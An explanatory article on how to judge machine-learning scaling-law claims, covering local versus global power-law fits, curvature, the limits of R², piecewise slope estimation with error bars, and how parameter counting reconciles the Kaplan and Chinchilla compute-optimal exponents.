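# When a power law fits only locally: how to judge scaling-law claims in machine learning

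## What a power law says, and why short stretches of other curves resemble one

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. Most of these formulas are power laws or contain one. A power law is a relation y = A·x^k with a fixed exponent k, and it appears as a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. Other sciences have long used power laws. For example, gravity weakens with the square of distance, and the energy a resting mammal burns rises with roughly the three-quarter power of its body mass.

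Before committing a large budget, a laboratory can train small models, fit a scaling law to the results, and use the fitted curve to guide its spending. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore calls scaling laws planning tools. Public forecasts of AI progress often extend the same kind of curve. Both uses depend on the curve continuing past the last measurement, and a good fit up to that point is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

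### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave the right token. A loss of 2 nats means the right token typically received a probability of e^−2, or about one in seven. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have had a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats.

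No model can reach zero loss, because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. The loss that even an ideal predictor would have is called the floor, or irreducible loss, and is written E.

The number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D describe the size of a training run. They determine the compute C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

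### A constant exponent

Because loss falls as models grow, we can write the power law as y = A·x^−α, with α positive. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln A − α·ln x, which is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot. For falling curves, it is convenient to drop the minus sign and give only the size of the slope, α.

Multiplying x by a factor λ multiplies y by λ^−α, whatever the starting value of x. This property is called scale invariance. With α = 0.076, a tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 0.84, whether x goes from one million to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. With an exponent this small, halving y takes about a 9,000-fold increase in x. An exponential curve such as y = e^−x is not scale invariant. Increasing x from 0.1 to 1 divides y by 2.5, while increasing it from 1 to 10 divides y by about 8,000.

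Conversely, any smooth positive curve that has this property for every λ must be a power law. If a quantity follows a power law, then no scale is special, which is a strong claim to make about any real system.

A power law has the same slope everywhere on a log-log plot, while the slope of other curves changes from point to point. The slope at one point, d ln y / d ln x, is the local exponent, which gives the percentage change in y for a one percent change in x. For e^−x, its size is x, which grows without limit. For a power law plus a constant floor, y = E + A·x^−α, its size is α·(1 − E/y), which is close to α when y is far above the floor E and falls towards zero as y approaches it.

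In statistics, "power law" can also describe how often events of each size occur. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) covers power laws of this kind in city populations, earthquake intensities and power outages. Small towns are common, for example, and giant cities are rare. The statistician in such a study counts events whose sizes are given. In a scaling study, the experimenter chooses a model size, trains the model and measures its loss, so tests designed for counts of events can't be applied unchanged. A power-law distribution of things to learn could, however, produce a power-law function for the loss that remains. A lemma in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows that if the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), then all items rarer than the K-th have a combined frequency proportional to K^−α. Everything below is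 about power-law functions.

### Two formulas from language modelling

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They condensed the results into three power laws, each for the case where one resource is scarce and the others are not:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

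L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The compute formula assumes the best division of compute between model size and data, and measures C in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84, a tenfold increase in data by 0.80, and a tenfold increase in compute by 0.89. Kaplan and colleagues used the formulas to predict the loss of larger models and, with some further fits, to decide how to use more compute. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so most of any additional compute should go into bigger models and little into more text.

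None of these formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they wrote that the trends must level off eventually, since language is not fully predictable. They also noticed that their own laws eventually contradict each other. Under their recommended division of compute, the data grows only as about C^0.26. By the law for data, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^−0.03, while by the law for compute it falls as C^−0.050. The two lines cross near 10^4 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, and beyond that point the laws cannot both be true. Kaplan and colleagues said these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

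Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This is the Chinchilla form, after the model they built with its help. The first term stands for the unpredictability of the text. The second is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens.

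The formula is mainly used to find the compute-optimal split, the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C = 6ND. At this optimum, shifting a little compute between parameters and data has no first-order effect on the loss, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.46 from this method and 0.49 and 0.50 from two others, all of which conflict with Kaplan's 0.73.

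Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a parameter penalty of 0.05 nats, a much larger data penalty of 0.25, and a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it penalties of 0.08 and 0.16 and a total loss of 1.94. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test that Hoffmann and colleagues ran.

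In the Chinchilla form, only the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law, and only when one resource varies while the other is fixed or plentiful. The loss therefore curves on a log-log plot unless the right floor is subtracted. For this reason, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fitting a power law is not in general the same as fitting a line to the loss on a log-log plot. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that the task would reduce to a linear regression if the floor were known. Researchers don't know the floor, however, and have to estimate it from the same runs as the exponent.

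### Why a smooth curve looks straight up close

Kaplan's formulas and Hoffmann's have different shapes, and yet each fitted its own data well. This is less surprising than it sounds. Write u = ln x, and let f(u) be ln y. Around any point u₀, a Taylor expansion gives

f(u) = f(u₀) + f′(u₀)·(u − u₀) + ½·f″(u₀)·(u − u₀)² + …

The first two terms form a straight line on the log-log plot, which is a power law with the local exponent at u₀. The third term is the first departure from that power law. Because a small difference in ln y is a relative difference in y, the tangent line's relative error in y is roughly half the curvature f″ times the square of the distance from u₀. This holds for any smooth, positive curve, whether or not it comes from a neural network.

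The error then depends on the width of the range. A tenfold range extends 1.15 units of u to either side of its centre, and a thousandfold range extends 3.45. The distance triples, so the error grows ninefold. If a curve departs from its tangent by one percent over the tenfold range, too little to see, it departs by about nine percent over the thousandfold range.

With unlimited data, the last term of the Chinchilla formula vanishes and leaves L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34, which is not a power law. Suppose someone knew only its values at five model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.32 to 3.2 billion parameters. The best straight line on the log-log plot has an exponent of 0.060 and an R² of 0.99 for ln L, and it comes within 0.6 percent, or 0.013 nats, of all five values. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their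 random seed, so noise would hide the curve's bend.

Extending the line gives the following.

| Parameters | Loss on the curve | Local exponent of the curve | Loss on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.46 | 0.107 | 2.36 |
| 1 billion | 2.04 | 0.059 | 2.06 |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 0.030 | 1.79 |
| 100 billion | 1.76 | 0.014 | 1.56 |
| 1 trillion | 1.72 | 0.007 | 1.36 |

At about 27 billion parameters, less than ten times the largest size in the fit, the line drops below 1.69, a value the curve never reaches. The fitted exponent of 0.060 is roughly the curve's local exponent at one billion parameters, where the measurements happened to be centred, and has little to do with the 0.34 in the formula. A fit over a thousandfold range, from 32 million to 32 billion parameters, would have made the mismatch visible, because the best line there misses by up to 6 percent, with the curve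 above it at both ends and below it in the middle. R² is still 0.94, though, so someone who checked only R² might well have accepted the fit.

Cosmologists use the same expansion to describe how the density of the early universe varied with scale. A review, *The Cosmological Parameters*, treats the power law there as an approximation, usually a good one, and includes the half-curvature term under the name "running". According to *Parameterizing the Power Spectrum*, the expansion can safely stop at that term if the local exponent's drift across the range is small compared with the exponent. In the Chinchilla example, the curvature at one billion parameters is 0.017. From there to the edge of the tenfold range, the exponent drifts by 0.019, a third of its value of 0.059. To the edge of the thousandfold range, the estimated drift is 0.057, nearly as large as the exponent, so even the expansion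 with its curvature term may not be reliable there.

A long extrapolation can go wrong even when the power law is exact. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with synthetic data that a misjudged exponent produces an error that grows with logarithmic distance from the runs. That error grows in proportion to the distance, while the error from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so a bend too slight to matter inside the fitted range can dominate far outside it.

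A similar problem arises in physics with fractals, whose detail is supposed to follow a power law in the resolution at which one looks. In *Randomness and Apparent Fractality*, Lidar, Malcai and colleagues (1996) scattered short rods at random along a line, divided the line into boxes and counted the boxes that contained part of a rod. This count is a power of the box size for a true fractal, but the exact formula for random rods is not a power law. When the rods covered one percent of the line, the log-log plot was still close to straight over more than two orders of magnitude, with an R² a little under 0.975. The apparent exponent depended on the density of the rods, and Lidar and colleagues approximated it with the local exponent at the midpoint of the range.

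In *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, Avnir, Biham and colleagues surveyed 96 experimental reports of fractals published in the Physical Review journals between 1990 and 1996, and found that the fitted ranges centred on 1.3 orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends for language models over much wider ranges, six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. But their exponents are so small that increasing the parameter count by six orders of magnitude reduces the predicted loss by less than a factor of three, and such a small change in loss makes it hard to distinguish one formula from another.

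Avnir and colleagues objected to concluding from a short straight line that an object is a fractal, but they did not dismiss short power laws as worthless. A fitted exponent condenses a complicated object into one number that researchers can compare across objects, and often the alternative is to throw the data away. The same distinction applies to a scaling law used only to interpolate between model sizes already trained.

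Biologists have faced this problem for longer. Kleiber's law, under which metabolic rate grows as the 3/4 power of body mass, goes back to 13 measurements that lay close to a line of slope 0.75. In *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, Painter (2005) examined collections of 391 and 619 mammal species and found that the slope rises with body mass. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* fits 637 mammals with a sum of two power laws, with exponents 1 and 2/3. The local exponent of this sum is the average of the two exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total, and it passes through 3/4 where the first term supplies a quarter of the total. A single power law fitted to the same animals has an exponent of about 0.72.

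Curvature could also explain why studies of small mammals found slopes near 2/3 and studies of large ones found slopes near 3/4. However, *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* reports a mean slope near 2/3 for mammals of all sizes, measured in the wild. It suggests that aquatic species, which shed heat more easily, may cause the apparent bend.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits curves to test scores as a function of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A line in the logarithm of compute and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling both fit the measurements well, but beyond the measured range the line keeps rising while the S-shaped curve flattens. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) treats each power law as local, using a formula that joins several power-law stretches with bends. The paper notes that, with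 enough stretches, this formula can fit any smooth function of one variable.

### Two ways for a fit to be local

So far "local" has meant that the exponent drifts. The line summarizes the measured range well, but a wider range would show that it is part of a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues got different lines when they separately fitted the first, middle and last third of the points that mark the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They left this curvature out of their analysis but noted that it might make even smaller models optimal at large budgets. Drift can also appear in more elaborate formulas. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) added a curvature term to the Chinchilla form because, for most groups of runs, the errors of the standard fit curved systematically with model size. Drift can appear over very short ranges too. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized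 Units*, the later half of each fitted stretch of training had a smaller slope than the earlier half, although each half covered only about a factor of two. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) tracks the drift directly by computing the slope between neighbouring model sizes.

A fit can also fail within the range it covers. The overall trend may be straight even though the data contain steps or bumps, or the line may describe an average of many curves that do not individually follow it. Kaplan and colleagues found what they called a "conspicuous lump" in their plot of loss against compute, where the best model changed from one layer to two, and they excluded the one-layer models from the fit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes larger irregularities, in which some curves stay flat before they fall and others fall, rise and fall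 again, a pattern known as double descent.

The two failures call for different measurements. Drift becomes visible over a wider range, so detecting it takes larger or smaller models than those already tested. Steps and bumps become visible when the data points are closer together, and a mixture of unlike curves only when someone plots the curves separately. The failures also affect different predictions. A drifting exponent can ruin the forecast for a model a hundred times larger while leaving every estimate inside the fitted range accurate. A bump may not affect that forecast, but it can still distort predictions for the next model up.

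## Measuring the slope in pieces

One can check whether an exponent drifts by computing the slope separately for each stretch of the scale instead of fitting one line to all the runs. This needs only a table of sizes and results, so a reader can often do it for a published scaling law.

### Slopes with error bars

Sort the runs by scale. For neighbouring scales x₁ < x₂ with results y₁ and y₂, the local exponent of a falling curve is

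α₁₂ = (ln y₁ − ln y₂) / (ln x₂ − ln x₁)

Each result carries noise, because networks trained from different random seeds end up slightly different. If the two results have independent relative errors r₁ and r₂, the standard error of the slope is

√(r₁² + r₂²) / (ln x₂ − ln x₁)

When each result is an average over n seeds, r is the relative deviation between seeds divided by √n.

The next step is to plot the slopes against scale. For a true power law, they scatter around a horizontal line by about the size of their error bars. A steady fall or rise means drift, and an isolated jump means a step or bump. Small zigzags mean little, because neighbouring slopes share a run. If that run came out too high by chance, the slope before it will be too low and the slope after it too high. The cleanest comparison is therefore between slopes that have no run in common.

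With many data points, one can fit a short line around each scale instead of using pairs of points. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) does this for simulated atmospheres, with windows half an order of magnitude wide. In some simulations the local exponent is constant at scales near 10 km, but in all of them it falls towards zero at the largest scales.

A bend also shows in the residuals of the single line, which are the measured values of ln y minus the fitted ones. Noise scatters their signs at random, whereas a bend puts one sign in the middle of the range and the other at both ends. The Wald–Wolfowitz test counts the runs of consecutive residuals with the same sign. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative residuals, chance alone gives 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) + 1 runs on average, and a bend gives fewer.

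Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, applied this test to small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. For each of eight primes, they trained networks of fourteen widths and fitted a power law to the test loss. They found exactly three stretches for every prime, 2.78 standard deviations below the roughly 8 expected by chance (standard deviation 1.8). The size of the local exponent ranged from 0.04 to 8.2, and its sign changed at widths of about 12 to 16, where the networks had memorized their training examples but still failed on many new ones. The fitted power laws still had R² between 0.857 and 0.906.

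### Ninety small image classifiers

For *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, researchers trained 90 image classifiers of two architectures on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 100 classes. ScaleCNN, a plain convolutional network, came in eight sizes from 22 thousand to 4.7 million parameters. MobileNetV2, which is designed to run with little computation, came in ten sizes from 214 thousand to 19.8 million. Within each architecture, they varied only the width of the network. They trained each size with five random seeds and measured the error rate, the share of test images the network misclassified.

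The single-line fits look good. ScaleCNN has an exponent of 0.156 with an R² of 0.965, and MobileNetV2 has 0.106 with an R² of 0.914. The exponents varied by only 0.002 and 0.001 across seeds, respectively. But the slopes between neighbouring sizes vary more. The published error rates give the following slopes for ScaleCNN, with standard errors for averages over five seeds.

| Parameters | Error rate (percent) | Local exponent | Standard error |
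|---|---|---|---|
| 21,936 to 80,348 | 58.29 to 43.27 | 0.230 | 0.004 |
| 80,348 to 175,336 | 43.27 to 37.09 | 0.197 | 0.006 |
| 175,336 to 306,900 | 37.09 to 33.51 | 0.181 | 0.007 |
| 306,900 to 679,756 | 33.51 to 29.95 | 0.141 | 0.007 |
| 679,756 to 1,198,916 | 29.95 to 28.19 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| 1,198,916 to 2,676,148 | 28.19 to 26.18 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| 2,676,148 to 4,738,596 | 26.18 to 24.68 | 0.103 | 0.011 |

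In the top row, the logarithm of the error rate falls by ln(58.29/43.27) = 0.298 while that of the parameter count rises by ln(80,348/21,936) = 1.298, a ratio of 0.230. Individual networks at these sizes varied from seed to seed by 0.45 and 0.40 percentage points, or 0.8 and 0.9 percent of the error rate. Averaging five seeds reduces this to about 0.35 and 0.41 percent, which combine to 0.54 percent. Dividing by 1.298 gives the standard error of 0.004.

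Suppose someone had trained only these two sizes and extended the line. The largest ScaleCNN has 59 times as many parameters as the second smallest, so the line would give an error rate of 43.27 × 59^−0.230, or about 17 percent. The measured value is 24.7 percent. Seed noise in the two small sizes can't account for a miss of nearly eight points, because it moves the prediction by only about 0.3 points, and would move it by only 0.8 if the researchers had trained one network per size.

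The top and bottom rows share no runs, and their slopes differ by 0.126, more than ten times the standard error of the difference. Besides the noise from seeds, the test set of 10,000 images adds as much as half a point of sampling error to each error rate. Much of this error should cancel because all the networks are tested on the same images. Even if none of it did, the difference would still be nearly three standard errors.

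None of the seven local exponents lies inside the single exponent's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.154 to 0.158. The interval is narrow because every seed produces nearly the same curve, so the fitted slope barely changes between seeds. It measures how repeatable the fitted slope is and doesn't test whether the curve has a single slope.

The residuals confirm the bend. The measured error rate is 9 percent above the fitted line at the smallest size, 6 percent below it in the middle and 6 percent above at the largest, while seed noise in the averages is at most about half a percent. The Wald–Wolfowitz test would have missed the bend here. The residuals form three stretches of the same sign, which is unremarkable because chance gives 4.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Eight points are too few for a test that uses only signs, and comparing the size of the residuals with the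 noise is far more sensitive.

The researchers had said they would consider a power law unsupported if its R² was below 0.9 or its residuals had systematic non-monotonic structure. The fits' average R² is above 0.9, but on a strict reading they fail the residual condition, because the residuals are curved in the researchers' own plot. The researchers called the power laws approximate and described the ScaleCNN curve as consistent with a smoothly bending power law.

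The paper describes ScaleCNN's local exponent as falling smoothly and monotonically from 0.23 to 0.10. The last three values in the table are 0.107, 0.092 and 0.103, so the decline isn't quite monotonic, but the differences between them are within the noise. The data above 680,000 parameters are therefore compatible with a new power law with an exponent of about 0.10. They are also compatible with a continuing slow decline in the exponent, because that range spans only a factor of seven.

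MobileNetV2 shows both kinds of local fit. Between its smallest sizes, the exponent falls from 0.44 to 0.08, then rises to 0.23, with standard errors of 0.03 or less. The researchers suspected seed noise and reran the smallest configurations, but the pattern held across all five seeds. They suggest, but did not test, that at certain widths an internal layer crosses a whole-number threshold, which changes the network's capacity abruptly. At the largest sizes, increasing the parameter count from 9.0 to 19.8 million lowers the error rate by only 0.14 points. The local exponent there is 0.006, with a standard error of the same size, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

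These results describe error rate, whereas most published scaling laws describe loss. Error rate is a bounded, nonlinear function of loss, so a power law in one need not be a power law in the other. As a rough check, the researchers fitted their final training losses and got exponents of 0.84 for ScaleCNN and 0.30 for MobileNetV2, five and three times those for error rate. Training loss is a poor substitute for test loss, since the largest networks had nearly memorized the training set, but the gap shows that comparing the error-rate exponents with the loss exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues is unreliable. The bends, too, were observed only in error rate on one small dataset. The data are enough to reject a constant exponent for ScaleCNN, but the researchers acknowledge that eight or ten sizes are too few to choose between a power law and other smooth formulas.

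### Why R² misses the bend

R² is one minus the ratio of the variance of the residuals to the variance of ln y. It therefore compares the line's misses with the total variation in the results, but the useful comparison is with the noise. ScaleCNN's error rate falls by more than half over the range, so misses of 6 to 9 percent look small by comparison.

A short calculation shows how forgiving this is. Let u be ln x measured from the middle of the range, and suppose that ln y = −s·u + ½κu², sampled evenly from u = −w to u = w without noise. The straight part has variance s²w²/3. The best line cannot absorb the curved part, which has variance κ²w⁴/45. Writing d = κw/s for the relative drift of the exponent from the middle to either end,

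R² = 1 / (1 + d²/15)

If d is 0.5, the exponent falls to a third of its starting value across the range, and R² is 0.98. If d is 1, the exponent falls from twice its average to zero, and R² is 0.94. A curve can therefore be flat by the end of the measurements and still pass an R² threshold of 0.9.

A straight line can also have a high R² on a log-log plot of a distribution that doesn't follow a power law. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes data on links between weblogs, for which the log-log plot was visibly concave. The straight line had an R² of 0.898, but the best power law fitted the data badly, while a log-normal distribution fitted almost all of the data very well.

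*Studies of Barkhausen Pulses in Ferroelectrics* (2018) gives a common rule of thumb for distributions, that a low R² is a valid reason to reject a power law but a high R² is no reason to accept one. For scaling curves, even rejecting a power law because of a low R² needs care, since a flatter power law has a lower R² with the same noise. If points scatter with variance σ² in ln y around a true power law with exponent α, R² is roughly α²V/(α²V + σ²), where V is the variance of ln x.

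Low R² values can have quite different causes. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports fits for several training algorithms on problems with different spectra. For plain gradient descent, R² falls from 0.985 to 0.251 across the problems. The paper attributes this drop to the curve bending as its exponent approaches zero. For an algorithm that uses only the sign of each gradient, R² falls to 0.003, which the paper attributes to noise.

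A slowly falling loss can also keep R² from dropping very low, because a straight line still approximates the curve well. This happens in the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), in some settings that should not produce a power law in theory. For some other fits, the paper used only the part of each curve that looked linear. This is a reasonable way to estimate a slope, but it makes a high R² even less informative.

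A better standard is whether the residuals are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* applies this standard to a two-variable formula by averaging the residuals over data sizes and repeated runs, then plotting them against model size. Adding a curvature term to the fit shrank the residuals to about the size of the variation between runs.

### The compute frontier in thirds

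The best-known piecewise fit in language modelling is in an appendix to Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They trained each model size for four different lengths, interpolated the loss curves, and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted a separate line to each third of the resulting frontier. The lines have visibly different slopes in their plot, although they don't report the values. They concluded that very small models give different projections from larger ones. This curvature in the frontier was one of their reasons for including models of up to 16 billion parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

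Neighbouring points often lie on the same training curve, so the 1,500 points are not independent measurements. An error bar calculated as if they were would be much too small.

On logarithmic axes, the floor in the Chinchilla formula bends the loss frontier, so a bend there is consistent with the formula. But the formula makes the best model size an exact power of compute, whatever the floor, so a bend in the plot of best model size against compute counts against it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this plot curves downwards at high compute, which affected their recommendations. Their fit of the full formula gave little weight to low-compute runs, which it matched poorly, and put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters. The frontier method, which used one straight line for all budgets, put it at 67 billion.

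*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) measures how the choice of runs changes the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute. It uses 245 of Hoffmann's runs, which other researchers had read off the published plots. All 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters gave an exponent of 0.67. Dropping the runs with a loss above 3.15 gave 0.56, and adding the larger models, with the same limit on loss, gave 0.48. With a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model would be 22, 13 or 9 times as large under these exponents. The 90 percent intervals for errors in reading the plots are at most about 0.02 wide, too narrow to explain the differences. However, the limit on loss selects runs by their outcome, which can itself shift a slope. The data also do not record the runs' learning rates, and some of the high-loss runs may have been badly tuned rather than typical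 of small scale.

The same ambiguity appears in *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models. It estimates the best model size at budgets from 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^21 operations, and the estimates at the highest budgets fall systematically below the fitted line. The exponent may be changing, but the analysis relied on checkpoints saved partway through training, some of them well before the final learning-rate decay, and this could produce the same pattern. The experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

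*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.044 when loss against compute is fitted with a single power law without a floor. A broken power law fitted to the same runs has an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. The paper suggests that the values near 0.05 common in the literature may be averages over two such phases. If so, extrapolating the single power law predicts a larger improvement from more compute than the large-scale runs support.

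### How long a piece should be

Shorter pieces locate a change in slope more precisely, but their slopes are noisier. Halving the distance between two runs in ln x doubles the standard error of the slope. Kaplan and colleagues estimated seed noise of 0.02 in the loss, which is a relative error of 0.8 percent for a language model with a loss of 2.5. The slope between two such models has a standard error of 0.005 if their sizes differ tenfold and 0.016 if they differ twofold. With an exponent of 0.076, the twofold comparison can reveal only a very large drift.

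Short pieces have a further disadvantage, because the drift from one piece to the next is smaller too. On a curve with curvature κ, the slopes of two adjacent pieces of width w differ by κw. They share their middle run, and if each run has relative noise σ, the difference has a standard error of √6·σ/w. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

κw² / (√6·σ)

Doubling the width of the pieces makes the drift four times as clear, which would otherwise take sixteen times as many runs.

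The Chinchilla formula with unlimited data has a curvature of 0.017 at one billion parameters, where seed noise is about one percent of the loss. For the drift in slope to reach two standard errors, each piece must span a factor of about 5.4 in model size. Three models, of roughly 190 million, 1 billion and 5.4 billion parameters, would be enough and would give slopes of about 0.075 and 0.047. If the three models covered only a tenfold range in total, the drift would be smaller than its standard error.

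It makes sense to start with two or three long pieces to see whether the exponent changes at all, and to divide them further only where the noise is low enough. But long pieces can hide changes in slope. For example, a single slope fitted across MobileNetV2's four smallest sizes would hide the changes from 0.44 to 0.08 to 0.23.

A general limit underlies this trade-off. Kirkley (2026), writing about cities and organisms in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, derived the smallest difference between exponents that any method of analysis can detect. For one system with independent Gaussian noise σ in ln y, the limit at two standard errors is 2σ/√S, where S is the sum of squared deviations of ln x from its mean. Adding runs lowers this limit, but spreading them over a wider range of x lowers it more.

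The noise also has to be independent, and in Kirkley's data it was not. A city that was richer than expected for its size in one year tended to stay so for decades. Using 51 years of data on 381 American metropolitan areas, Kirkley found that treating the yearly deviations as independent overstated the precision of the exponent sixfold. Because the deviations persist, telling apart theories of how income scales with population would take centuries to millennia of records from a single city. Scaling studies of neural networks also have persistent deviations. If a learning rate suits medium-sized models but not large ones, every seed of the large models will be worse by a similar amount. The error bars will be small because the results vary little between seeds, but the slope will still be wrong.

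## Checking what was counted, what was left out and how the runs were tuned

A slope with small error bars can still be wrong. The experimenter may have miscounted the quantity on the horizontal axis, left a term out of the formula, or trained some model sizes worse than others. All three errors affected the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. This is the best-documented case of researchers mistaking a local power law for a general one. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent at 0.50.

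### Two ways to spend the same budget

If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times as large, trained on 6.5 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.50 implies increasing both model size and text 32 times. Kaplan's law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had about half a token per parameter. Under Hoffmann's law, the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

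At small scale the two laws give similar model sizes. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under their own. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. But a mistake of this size matters little, because by Kaplan's own estimate a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

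The gap widens as the compute budget grows. Gopher used 576 times as much compute, and with that increase the two exponents scale 4.68 and 2.86 billion parameters up to about 480 and 69 billion. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the Chinchilla formula to Hoffmann's data. If their version is right, an optimal split could match the loss of the 480-billion-parameter model with roughly a third of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, assuming the formula is true and changing only the split.

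### Counting the parameters

A language model begins with an embedding layer, a table that holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Some models have another table for positions in the text. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of the parameter count because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters, including those in these tables.

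Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, asked what Kaplan's way of counting would have found if Hoffmann's law were true. Let N be the number of parameters outside the embeddings and N_T the total. A transformer, the standard type of language model, with l layers and width d has about 12ld² parameters outside the embeddings. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as d³. The embedding table has d numbers per row, so it grows only as d, or as N^(1/3). This gives

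N_T = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the list of Hoffmann's models and got ω = 47,491. They left the exponent free, and the fit gave 0.34, close to the expected 1/3.

They then put N_T into the Chinchilla form. Kaplan's compute also leaves out the embeddings, so C = 6ND and the number of tokens is C/(6N). The loss becomes

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B·(6N/C)^β

To find the best N for a given C, they set the derivative with respect to N to zero. With K standing for a constant, the result is

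C = K·N·(N + ωN^(1/3))^((1+α)/β) / (N + (ω/3)·N^(1/3))^(1/β)

If ω were zero, this would reduce to the usual power law, N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). With embeddings it is not a power law, because the balance between N and N^(1/3) inside the brackets shifts as the model grows. It does have a local exponent g = d ln N / d ln C, given by

1/g = 1 − (1/β)·(N^(2/3) + ω/9)/(N^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((1+α)/β)·(N^(2/3) + ω/3)/(N^(2/3) + ω)

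The table below evaluates this formula with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the values from Epoch AI's refit.

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Embeddings' share of all parameters | Local exponent g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100 thousand | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

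Pearce and Song distinguish three phases. For very small models, g approaches β/(β + α/3), or 0.76. For very large ones, it approaches β/(α+β), or 0.51, the exponent of the law for total parameters. The transition between them lies around 10 million parameters, where embeddings make up half of the model. Between the two limits, g first rises to a peak of about 0.98 near 2 million parameters, then falls.

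The rise occurs because Kaplan's count excludes embedding parameters. When the parameters outside the embeddings grow tenfold, from 1 to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5-fold, from 5.7 to 20 million.

Kaplan's models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so they covered all three phases. Pearce and Song simulated loss curves for 20 model sizes over this range and fitted one power law to the points with the lowest loss for their compute. The exponent was 0.78 with the Epoch AI constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's own. Hoffmann's law therefore nearly reproduces Kaplan's 0.73 when parameters are counted in Kaplan's way over Kaplan's range.

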